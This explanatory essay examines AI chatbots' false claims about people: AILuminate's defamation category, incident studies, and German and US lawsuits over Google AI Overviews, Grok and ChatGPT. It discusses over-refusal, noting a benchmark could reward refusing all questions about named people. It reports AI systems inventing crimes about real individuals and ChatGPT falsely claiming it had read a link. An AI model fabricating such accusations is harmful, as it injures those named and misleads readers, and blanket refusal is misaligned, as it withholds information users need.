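Wolf River can sue for defamation, but AILuminate, the best-known safety benchmark with a defamation category, would probably not count the claim about the company. AILuminate is made by MLCommons, an industry consortium, whose *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists twelve hazards in version 1.0, including defamation. A response counts as defamation if it is "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation".

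None of the other eleven hazards covers false statements in general, although the one for unqualified medical, legal, financial and electoral advice would include some. A chatbot that gave the wrong death toll for an earthquake would break no rule on the list. AILuminate therefore covers false claims about people but leaves most other hallucinations to other tests.

Each part of the definition excludes something:

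| Condition | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | True statements, however damaging | Elin Marsh, the fictional vet, failed her licensing exam twice |
| Verifiably | Opinions, and accusations that no evidence can settle | Marsh was cruel to a former partner in private |
| Likely to injure reputation | Harmless mistakes | Marsh was born in June, not March |
| Living | The dead | Marsh's late grandfather committed war crimes |
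| Person | Companies, on the ordinary reading | The attorney general is suing Wolf River |

The word "verifiably" is probably there because graders need to be able to show that a response is wrong. But it excludes some of the accusations that are hardest to live with. Marsh could refute an invented conviction with a court record, whereas no record would show that she had never been cruel to someone in private.

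James Keene's lawsuit against Google shows how true and false statements about a person can be closely related. Bot Mutiny reports that Google, when asked about Keene's net worth, allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity". Keene has a drug conviction, so a grader might not call that statement verifiably false. In June 2026, Google allegedly stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina, which is much more clearly false.

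The exclusion of companies is not clear-cut, because a claim about a small firm is often also a claim about the people who run it. Four of Wolf River's officers are suing alongside the company, and some of the AI Overviews named them, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, a repost of a Volokh Conspiracy article. An answer that said an officer took part in the alleged deception could meet the definition even if one that named only the company did not.

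In other respects, AILuminate's definition is broader than those in the policy frameworks. It doesn't require a confident tone, so it can cover a hedged accusation. It covers errors from any source, including the copied report that Marsh lost her licence. It also doesn't require fault, though most courts would, which makes sense because AILuminate tests outputs rather than anyone's conduct.

The related "privacy" hazard covers sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's security, and the "hate" hazard covers responses that demean people because of sensitive personal characteristics. The insult about Marsh's exam results fits none of the three hazards. The benchmark also focuses on users with "malicious or vulnerable intent", whereas Riehl was a journalist asking an ordinary question about a lawsuit.

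Incident databases, which classify cases after the fact, can also focus on the person a false claim is about. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), concerns false statements that Google's models allegedly made about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, including accusations of sexual assault. The entry explains its classification by referring to allegedly false and defamatory content about an individual. The OECD cautions that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

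### Who the reported incidents harmed

Single cases can't show how often this happens. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, looked for patterns in 499 publicly reported incidents. They combined the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, where people review incidents by hand, and kept the cases in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it curates incidents automatically and defines them more broadly.

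Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. For each incident they recorded up to two groups of people harmed, up to two types of harm, and every failure that contributed. If a report was unclear about whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst plausible outcome.

This scheme separates causes from harms. Hallucination is a cause and defamation is a harm, so the same incident can have both labels. The figures most relevant to false claims about people are these:

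| Label | Cause or harm | Times used | As a share of 499 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Cause | 198 | 40% |
| Hallucination | Cause | 56 | 11% |
| Misinformation, all types | Harm | 84 | 17% |
| Reputational harm, all types | Harm | 80 | 16% |
| Loss of confidence or trust | Reputational harm | 58 | 12% |
| Defamation | Reputational harm | 22 | 4% |

The shares for whole categories are upper limits, because one incident can involve two harms from the same category.

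Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. They argue that people who choose to benefit from a technology would normally accept its risks, but that this check fails when the risks fall on somebody else. They also note that safety labels, like the ones Singapore has proposed, are unlikely to reach people who never use the product. Both points apply to anyone a chatbot falsely accuses.

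The numbers support a separate category less directly, however. Most of the harm to non-users came from malicious or undisclosed use, including many deepfakes, rather than from hallucination. Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to people who had been using or running the system. Reputational harm was also the only category that tended to fall on users, developers and deployers rather than on outsiders. This is probably because 58 of the 80 cases involved lost trust, which would include companies and professionals embarrassed by their own tools, but the paper does not break the figures down this way.

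The 22 defamation cases are therefore the closest match to false claims about people, but they seem to include deliberate fakes, since the paper mentions deepfakes that defamed people by making them appear to say offensive things. In an earlier study, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify reports of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and found that most incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to generative AI, but the studies also used different methods.

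The databases depend on what people report, and Li and colleagues warn that sensational or familiar topics such as deepfake impersonation may be overrepresented. False claims about private individuals may well be underrepresented, because an incident enters a database only if somebody notices it and makes it public. A landlord who quietly rejects an applicant because of a false claim neither notices the error nor publicizes it. The 4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how common such claims are. The argument for a separate category rests more on who bears the harm than on how many incidents researchers have counted.

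### People and events

Li and colleagues classify misinformation separately from reputational harm. Their misinformation category includes spreading false beliefs, polluting the supply of information and eroding trust in it. These mainly harm readers and the public, and the separate category helps explain why false claims about events need different treatment from false claims about people.

When a chatbot invents a crime or a lawsuit, it usually names a culprit or a defendant, and if the name belongs to a real person, that person has reason to complain. If a chatbot reports that a flood killed forty people when it killed four, readers are misinformed and some may be frightened, but nobody's reputation has suffered and no individual could sue for defamation. Li and colleagues cite an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused a dip in the US stock market. Although the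 image was a fake rather than a chatbot's mistake, it shows how a false event can cost many people money without accusing anyone.

When a chatbot makes a false claim about a person, often only that person can notice the error and demand a correction, and they may not know about the claim. Anyone who knows what happened, or an official body, may be able to challenge a false claim about an event. False claims about events can be just as serious, since a chatbot that sent people towards a flood could kill them, which is worse than most damage to a reputation.

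Many claims are about both an event and a person. If the chatbot adds that the dam's chief engineer ignored a warning, the flood story is now also about an identifiable person, even if it doesn't name them. The false story about Wolf River also seems to have grown out of a true one, since the attorney general did sue several solar companies in 2022. A fact-checker who checked only whether the lawsuit existed would have approved the summary. Checking a claim about a person means confirming both that the event took place and that this person had the role described.

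### Whether defamation law is enough

One objection to a separate category is that the law already protects reputation. The objection has some merit, since courts have begun to let ordinary defamation claims against AI companies go forward, including part of Keene's case. On July 24, 2026, the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck had settled a similar case against Meta in August 2025, and PPC Land reports that Meta then took him on as an adviser.

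But denying a motion to dismiss only allows a case to continue, which can take a long time. In November 2025 the parties in Keene's case told the judge that a trial would last about a week, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025). Nearly a year later, Keene was still amending his complaint, and he alleges that false statements were appearing as late as September 2026, about sixteen months after the first.

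Those who sue are also unusual. They include a radio host, an activist, a man whose life became a television series and a company with its own general counsel, and all of them found out what the systems had written about them. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation lawsuits in the United States over two years, a number that reflects who can sue more than how many false claims there are. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, told reporters that she expected few such cases to reach trial because companies would settle the ones they might lose. If she is right, lawsuits may compensate some claimants while producing few rulings that help anyone else.

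Even among those who sue, the law makes it easier for some to win than others. The Volokh Conspiracy considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. A US public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person generally needs to prove only negligence, but may lack evidence of financial loss, such as a cancelled contract.

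The objection does hold against anyone who thinks a new category creates a new legal right. A chatbot can fail AILuminate's defamation test without its provider being liable to anyone, and Wolf River has a claim in court over a statement the test would probably ignore. But a benchmark category can prompt developers to look for false accusations before release, rather than leaving the subjects to discover them. Defamation law gives developers a reason to do this but doesn't specify what to test.

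### Whether the category encourages refusals

A second worry is that developers will avoid false claims about people by making their systems refuse to discuss those people. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that legal liability will similarly lead AI search tools to stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. That would hurt small firms that rely on search for customers. However, the argument is about businesses rather than politicians, and it depends on legal liability, which a benchmark does not impose.

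AILuminate's grading method strengthens this worry. MLCommons grades a system on the percentage of its responses that violate the standard, so a chatbot that refused every question about a named person could get a perfect score for defamation. A developer who tuned a model only for that grade would have a reason to make it say nothing about a senator's real fraud conviction. Kalai and colleagues found the opposite problem in most benchmarks, which reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

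The definition does not require a model to stay silent about public figures, because a true statement is never a violation. But a model may be unable to distinguish its true statements from its false ones. Ferrando and colleagues induced a model to refuse a question about even a well-known player, so a crude safeguard could make a model refuse questions about public figures. This does not show that the defamation category has had that effect in practice. A simple check would be to report, next to the defamation score, how often the system correctly answers ordinary questions about public figures.

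Refusals also do less harm when the question is about an obscure person than when it is about a famous one. If a chatbot declines to say whether Elin Marsh has a criminal record, the user can consult an official source. If it declines to discuss a senator's voting record, it withholds information that voters need and that reliable pages usually contain. It therefore makes sense for developers to make a system more cautious about accusations against obscure people than about the public acts of famous ones. Keene is a harder case because he is known mainly for one story, which involves both his own conviction and another man's suspected murders. Refusing to discuss him would prevent the false claim that he received a life sentence, but it would also leave out his work for the FBI.

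## The view that a generated claim is the provider's own statement

One view is that a provider should be responsible for its chatbot's false accusations as a newspaper is for its articles. Search engines have long had lighter duties because they point to pages that other people wrote. On this view, those lighter duties should not apply to a model that composes new sentences. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the difference as "authorship rather than retrieval".

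According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), security writer Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers, and that blaming faulty AI should not excuse it. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by replacing its writers with software.

The comparison works well for deciding whose statement it is, but less well for deciding fault, which many courts also require before they award damages. A court can ask what a human writer knew when she wrote a sentence, but if a model wrote it, perhaps nobody at the company has ever read it.

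### The overviews about two Munich publishers

Munich Regional Court I has worked out this view in the most detail of any court, in a judgment of May 28, 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints, which sells its books and magazines through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its companies, which publishes on technology and history.

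When a user typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. On January 20, 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to subscription traps, in which customers unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions, and named two other businesses in brackets. It listed as signs of the alleged scam that the firm often changed its name, ignored letters and failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. The overview ended with advice, such as not paying unjustified demands. A second version, on January 26, added a claim about bills for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

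The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the two businesses, and Google offered nothing substantial against it. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers filled it in. According to the publishers, a search on February 10 still produced similar text. Google asked for more information on February 24. The overviews later changed, and one version included a note not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

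### Why the search-engine rules did not apply

Under German law, a court can order someone to stop violating another's rights without finding them at fault. The law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes the violation by their own conduct, and an indirect one, who contributes to it. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engine operators as indirect interferers and held that they have to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people could not sensibly use the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page might put operators out of business. It added that an operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and so can't investigate what they wrote.

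Google relied on this precedent, but the Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. The ordinary list of links already makes the web usable, so the overview is an optional extra. Google can also compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their authors.

The court then explained why it considered the text Google's own. The overviews answered the user's question, arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used, and gave advice. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overviews contained claims that no linked page made, including the connection with the two other businesses.

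In a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, the Federal Court of Justice held operators responsible in principle for the search terms they suggest, but generally only once they know of a possible violation. This ruling did not help Google either, because the Munich court thought that an overview goes further than autocomplete by answering a question rather than only suggesting one.

Perhaps the court's most important argument for the subjects of false claims is that they may have nobody else to sue. The people who wrote the linked pages never made the invented claim, so the publishers had no case against them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company whose complaint needed some investigation would have nobody to sue.

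The judgment is narrower than some of the coverage suggests, however. The court said that a provider's duty to check an overview might arise only after someone reports it, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had reported the overviews twice. It did reject limiting the duty to obvious violations. A duty that arises only after a report fits awkwardly with the court's conclusion that Google was directly liable and could not rely on a notice-and-takedown rule. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is.

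### Links, warnings and free speech

Google argued that the links allowed readers to check the sources, and that readers knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers could check, but held that being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. Under German press law, a newspaper is already liable for a front-page headline that makes a complete claim, whatever the article inside adds, because many people read only the headline. The court found that the overviews were similarly complete and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. It also pointed out that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

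A careful reader of the law firm's article would have noticed that it did not mention the publishers. But a lack of support in the linked pages is a poor sign that an overview is wrong. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes an analysis by Oumi, an AI company, in which the linked pages did not support 56% of the overviews' correct answers.

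The court's finding about warnings depends on what these overviews displayed: the label "Übersicht mit KI" (AI Overview) and a three-dot menu with more information about the source. The court did not decide whether a prominent warning beside the accusation would have changed that finding.

The court treated part of the text, including the phrase about dubious business practices, as opinion, which German free speech law protects even when it is unreasonable. The court accepted that Google, though a foreign company, could in principle rely on this protection. But it gave Google's interest little weight because the opinion was an algorithm's output rather than anyone's conviction, and because offering overviews was mainly a business activity. The opinion also rested on false factual claims.

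The false facts alone might have been enough to decide the point. The court's reasoning about convictions is more open to dispute, because a warning about a real scam is useful to readers even if its author believes nothing. In this passage, the court weighed Google's interest in speaking but not the public's interest in receiving such warnings.

### What the court ordered

The court banned most of the claims. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. Google had argued that the original texts no longer appeared, but it had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and it could not rule out that its system would produce the claims again. The court refused to limit the ban to Germany. It ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher to pay 10%.

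The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first was to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collection firm. The court did not find this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The second was to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found this claim in neither overview, although the last line of the first overview describes "a known scam" in almost the same words. The court may have read that line as describing the scam and not the publishers.

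The burden of proof also explains why the court treated some of the banned claims as false. In German law, someone who makes a damaging factual claim about another person or company generally has to show that it is true. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and name changes, but the court held that reviews by unknown users did not establish the facts. The ban therefore covers some claims that may have paraphrased real complaints. The court held that Google had adopted these claims by putting them into its own words.

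This extends the view beyond invented claims, so a provider can be responsible even for a reasonably faithful summary of a page that turns out to be wrong. The fictional vet Elin Marsh, whom a news site mistakenly reported as having lost her licence, could use the same reasoning against a chatbot that had reworded the report.

The court granted an interim injunction after one hearing, based on documents and sworn statements, and awarded no damages. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the ruling was not yet final and that Google planned to appeal. The claimants are companies, whose reputations German law protects through a version of the personality right that individuals have. For individuals, this right also rests partly on human dignity, so the court's reasoning would probably apply to them at least as strongly.

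### Grok, perfume and the other German rulings

Eight months earlier, a court in Hamburg had reached a similar result in much less detail. On August 6, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaigning group Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

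Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) issued an interim injunction against xAI on September 23, without a hearing. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's posts as its own by presenting them on an account it ran, and that AI authorship made no difference. The court reasoned that users would, if anything, give the statements extra weight because Grok's output described them as based on facts.

The order is weak evidence of how a contested case would end, because xAI had a chance to respond but did not address whether the claim was true. Grok's reply was also a public post on a company account, which looks more like the company's own statement than an answer in a private chat does.

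Berlin Regional Court II took a different approach to AI Overviews on June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company objected to overviews that named its products and linked to sellers of cheaper "scent twins". According to *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court found that Google was not using the trademarks to promote its own goods. Users would see the overviews as a way of presenting search results, and every statement linked to a matching result.

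Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. The firm notes that search engines have always processed other people's content automatically, and questions whether writing the results in ordinary sentences should make them the provider's own statements. It also warns that liability for every generated sentence could lead companies to restrict too much content.

These concerns are reasonable for accurate summaries, but much weaker when no source contains the claim. The two rulings also answered different legal questions, since a sentence can be Google's own statement without advertising Google's goods. In the Berlin case, the overviews mostly matched the pages they linked to. SKW Schwarz likewise concludes that the rulings don't necessarily conflict.

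Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on provider liability. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted it in principle under competition law, and in May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, but the Munich case cannot reach that court in its present form because German procedure does not allow such appeals in interim injunction cases. The Hamm case is therefore more likely to produce an authoritative ruling, though that ruling would concern competition, not personal reputation.

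### Starbuck's two lawsuits

Individuals have brought several of the main North American cases. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google for at least $1.5 million over an AI Overview that allegedly called him a convicted sex offender. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, he alleges that organisers cancelled one of his concerts after seeing it. His case could show whether a Canadian court would follow the Munich court's reasoning when the generated statement is about a person.

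The American activist Robby Starbuck has sued two providers. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reported that he sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had invented a connection between him and the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The two sides settled that August, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot's words were Meta's own.

He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he asked for $15 million. The Delaware Superior Court lists 22 outputs that Google's systems allegedly produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They stated that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had a 2001 conviction for assault, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. One attributed a stalking accusation to an ex-wife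 who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the outputs are true.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that the false claims in the two lawsuits appear to be largely different. The one clear overlap is that four of the Google outputs also placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot. This may be because news reports about the Meta lawsuit had by then repeatedly mentioned him alongside the riot, but neither case has established this.

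Starbuck first complained in December 2023, when Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. When Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said that the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations and that the company had addressed them in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as about Bard. But the court notes that Starbuck is not suing over the Bard answers, and all 22 outputs came later.

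Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, reports its argument that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams rejected all of Google's grounds for dismissal:

| Google's argument | Judge Adams's answer | What Starbuck would still have to prove |
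|---|---|---|
| He does not identify who received the outputs | He mentions his children, colleagues, two people who approached him and 2.8 million users | That other people received these particular outputs |
| Warnings meant that no reasonable reader would rely on the outputs | The record does not show which warnings readers saw | That a reasonable reader could have believed the outputs |
| He alleges no facts that show actual malice | His complaints to Google and the chatbot's alleged admission are enough for now | Actual malice, by clear and convincing evidence |
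| He does not allege damage, as Tennessee law requires | Emotional distress is enough in Tennessee | That the outputs caused him harm |

Google also relied on Mark Walters's failed suit against OpenAI, but that court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, and Delaware law does not require Starbuck to show that a reader believed the claims.

Surviving a motion to dismiss proves very little, because Judge Adams had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and decide whether he could conceivably win. US federal courts are stricter and require a plausible claim. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive.

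The ruling also gives almost no support to the view that a generated claim is the provider's own statement. Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, and the judge expressly took no position on whether such defamation claims are viable. In Munich, by contrast, the parties disputed whose statement the output was, and the court decided the question.

### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

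Two of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot's output. That output allegedly included a statement that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. If the admission of bias were true, it would be powerful evidence of actual malice.

Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the admission, and that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly lying about him. Judge Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out. With no evidence yet in, she thought it possible that the system could examine its own programming and had described it accurately. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the same theory under a subtitle about a chatbot that "allegedly rats out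 its maker".

The admission is weak evidence. A language model writes about its own design the same way it writes about Starbuck, by producing probable text. Training does not normally give it information about what executives intended, and it cannot count other users' conversations unless somebody connects it to the records. It can invent a convincing figure as exact as 2,843,917, just as it can invent a conviction with a date. Google's records and the testimony of its engineers would be much better evidence. If they show a deliberate bias, Starbuck won't need the admission. Otherwise, a jury would have little reason to trust it.

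The letters that Starbuck sent to Google are more promising. Google's legal department received them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs. US courts have accepted a refusal to correct a known falsehood as evidence of actual malice. But the judge had not seen the letters and did not know which claims they mentioned. A letter about one invented crime would not necessarily show that Google knew about a different one that its system produced weeks later. Starbuck must also show that the particular people responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice, rather than attributing it to the company as a whole.

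A public figure suing in the United States would therefore have to prove more than that the words are Google's own. Google's state of mind did not matter in the Munich case because the publishers sought an injunction.

### When the record is real but the summary distorts it

Starbuck alleges that Google's systems invented crimes and attributed them to him. Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and xAI are harder cases because he does have a legal record. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts Grybniak's suits as the eighth and ninth claims of this kind in US courts.

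The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering the offering. The offering had raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. A federal court found that he had broken the registration rules but left the fraud allegations for trial because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty.

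The AI answers allegedly went further than this record:

| Claim about Grybniak | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| The SEC accused him of fraud | Yes |
| A court found that he sold unregistered securities | Yes |
| A court found that he committed fraud | No |
| He admitted fraud | No |

Grok allegedly attributed the finding of fraud to both the SEC and a federal court ruling. Volokh thinks the first attribution seems quite true and the second incorrect. Grybniak also alleges the answers continued after he told both companies about the errors.

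Newspapers often face this kind of claim when they summarise court cases, and the view that the output is the provider's own statement fits it fairly well. The SEC never wrote that a court had found fraud, so whoever wrote the summary made the error. Google could still describe the error as a misreading of a real source, but a newspaper that confused an accusation with a verdict would have no better excuse. After the Munich ruling, Google told The Decoder that overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web" and can occasionally misinterpret it.

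It is hard to judge how much the error matters. US courts generally overlook small inaccuracies if the main point of a statement is true. Even an accurate summary would tell readers that a regulator had accused Grybniak of fraud and that he had paid a six-figure penalty. Some would think no worse of him if they also read that a court had found fraud. Others, such as a bank deciding whether to take him as a client, might treat a finding very differently from an accusation.

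Treating the summary as the provider's own statement would also give the provider a newspaper's defences. US law generally protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, even when the allegations turn out to be false. Google and xAI could probably rely on that protection if an answer repeated the SEC's allegations as allegations, but it would be much harder to do so if the answer presented them as a court's finding.

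## The view that warnings and lack of fault excuse the provider

In the United States, a person who sues a newspaper over a false statement generally has to show that readers could have taken it as fact and that the newspaper was at fault. AI providers want the same treatment. They argue that they should not owe damages for a false claim, even if a court regards the words as theirs, because they warn users about errors and work hard to reduce them.

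A model writes by picking probable words. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI has suggested that because its output is "probabilistic", it can never really count as fact. This is probably the weakest argument for the view, because readers react to the sentence in front of them, and one that gives the date of a man's conviction looks like a fact however the software produced it.

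The lack of a human author matters more, because a court has no writer whose knowledge it can examine. Staff also could not easily review each answer before users see it, since ChatGPT answers within seconds. Christopher Jules White, an expert for OpenAI, said that monitoring the accuracy of such answers is not technically feasible and that trying to do so in real time would undercut the product's main benefits.

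Users also influence what a chatbot writes. Above the Law, a legal news site, warns that if OpenAI were liable for what its chatbot wrote about Mark Walters, people could ask a chatbot to make up a story and then sue over it. Courts could handle many such cases by rejecting claims from people who asked for the falsehood themselves.

The strongest argument for this view concerns strict liability, under which a provider would have to pay for every false statement, however careful it had been. That would probably put much more pressure on providers to refuse questions about people than a benchmark such as AILuminate does.

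### Riehl's questions and ChatGPT's answers

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF) sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigations of the group. Fred Riehl edited AmmoLand, a gun-rights news site, and sat on SAF's board. He had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. When he opened ChatGPT that day, he had already seen SAF's press release about the lawsuit and had a copy of the complaint.

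OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes Riehl's exchanges with ChatGPT. He first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then began a new session and supplied only a link. This version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not retrieve documents. When Riehl entered the link again with no other text, ChatGPT produced a summary of a quite different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF. He asked whether ChatGPT could read the link, and it answered yes and named the defendant as Walters.

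Walters had never held either post. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) adds that ChatGPT produced a complete complaint in a non-existent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Alan Gottlieb founded SAF. The text accused Walters of spending SAF's money on himself and manipulating bank statements to hide it.

Riehl searched online and found no such accusation. The case number ChatGPT had supplied belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, about twenty months before SAF sued. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was completely made up. Riehl never published it. The next day, he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word and could not reproduce the error.

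OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. At sign-up, it told users that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information. In its terms of use, which Riehl accepted twice, it advised users to check the accuracy of output, and below the text box it warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had used the service since January and had already received what he called "flat-out fictional" answers.

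The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss Walters's lawsuit in January 2024. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that the output did not state actual facts, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters could recover no damages. Any one of these findings would have been enough, but they differ in how far they would protect other providers:

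| Finding | What it depended on in this case | Other claims it might defeat |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would take the output as fact | Riehl's experience, his copy of the complaint and the warnings | Claims where the reader had similar knowledge, or nearly all claims if general warnings are enough |
| No negligence | Walters offered no evidence of normal industry practice | Claims that rely only on the fact that models make mistakes |
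| No actual malice | Walters is a public figure and had not told OpenAI about the error | Most claims by public figures who did not complain first |
| No damages | Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm and never asked for a correction | Some claims without proof of loss |

### Whether a reader could have believed it

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four circumstances that Cason emphasised: ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document, the terms of use mentioned inaccuracies, Riehl had the real complaint, and he quickly recognised the fabrication.

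Of these, only the terms of use would apply to every user. A landlord who asks a chatbot about an applicant has no court document to compare with the answer, and usually does not know the applicant. How far this finding extends to other users therefore depends on how much the general warnings counted. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if the warnings are enough on their own, this kind of litigation is over. But the passage he quotes from the ruling describes "a reasonable user like Riehl", who knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) also distinguishes people who might have been deceived from those who, as in Walters's case, knew about the hallucination and were investigating it.

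Riehl may have been less sceptical than the ruling suggests. OpenAI wrote that he instantly knew the output was wrong, but Walters quotes testimony in which Riehl called it "very convincing" and said he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl's business partner, Brian Johnson, agreed that the accusation could be true, and Riehl testified that he did not know it was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. He also said that he had not believed ChatGPT's message that it lacked internet access, because its later answers convinced him that it had access.

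The two accounts are partly compatible. Riehl knew immediately that the output did not describe the lawsuit against Ferguson, but he suspected for a while that it described a different, real lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledged this suspicion in a footnote and argued that no reasonable user could have read the output that way.

Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". But a person who checks an accusation usually thinks it might be true. Riehl could settle the matter by calling the supposed claimant, but a reader with nobody to call might go on suspecting Walters.

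### Whether OpenAI was at fault

Georgia requires a defamation plaintiff to show at least ordinary negligence. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains, this means falling short of what a reasonable publisher, with the skill and experience typical of the profession, would have done. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors in AI output, and Walters did not try to rebut him.

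His main argument was that releasing ChatGPT was itself careless. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations* quotes his lawyer as saying that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". Cason answered that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Otherwise, she reasoned, no company could operate a large language model, no matter how much care it took.

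This reasoning would help every provider, since they all know their models make mistakes. But it leaves room for more specific complaints. A claimant with an expert witness might show that a company had skipped a cheap precaution that its competitors used, such as checking criminal accusations against a source before displaying them.

Goldman sees a drawback in relying on industry practice. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard by which a court would judge it, while smaller companies may struggle to meet it. Disputes over the standard can also make lawsuits expensive, which hurts small providers and most claimants.

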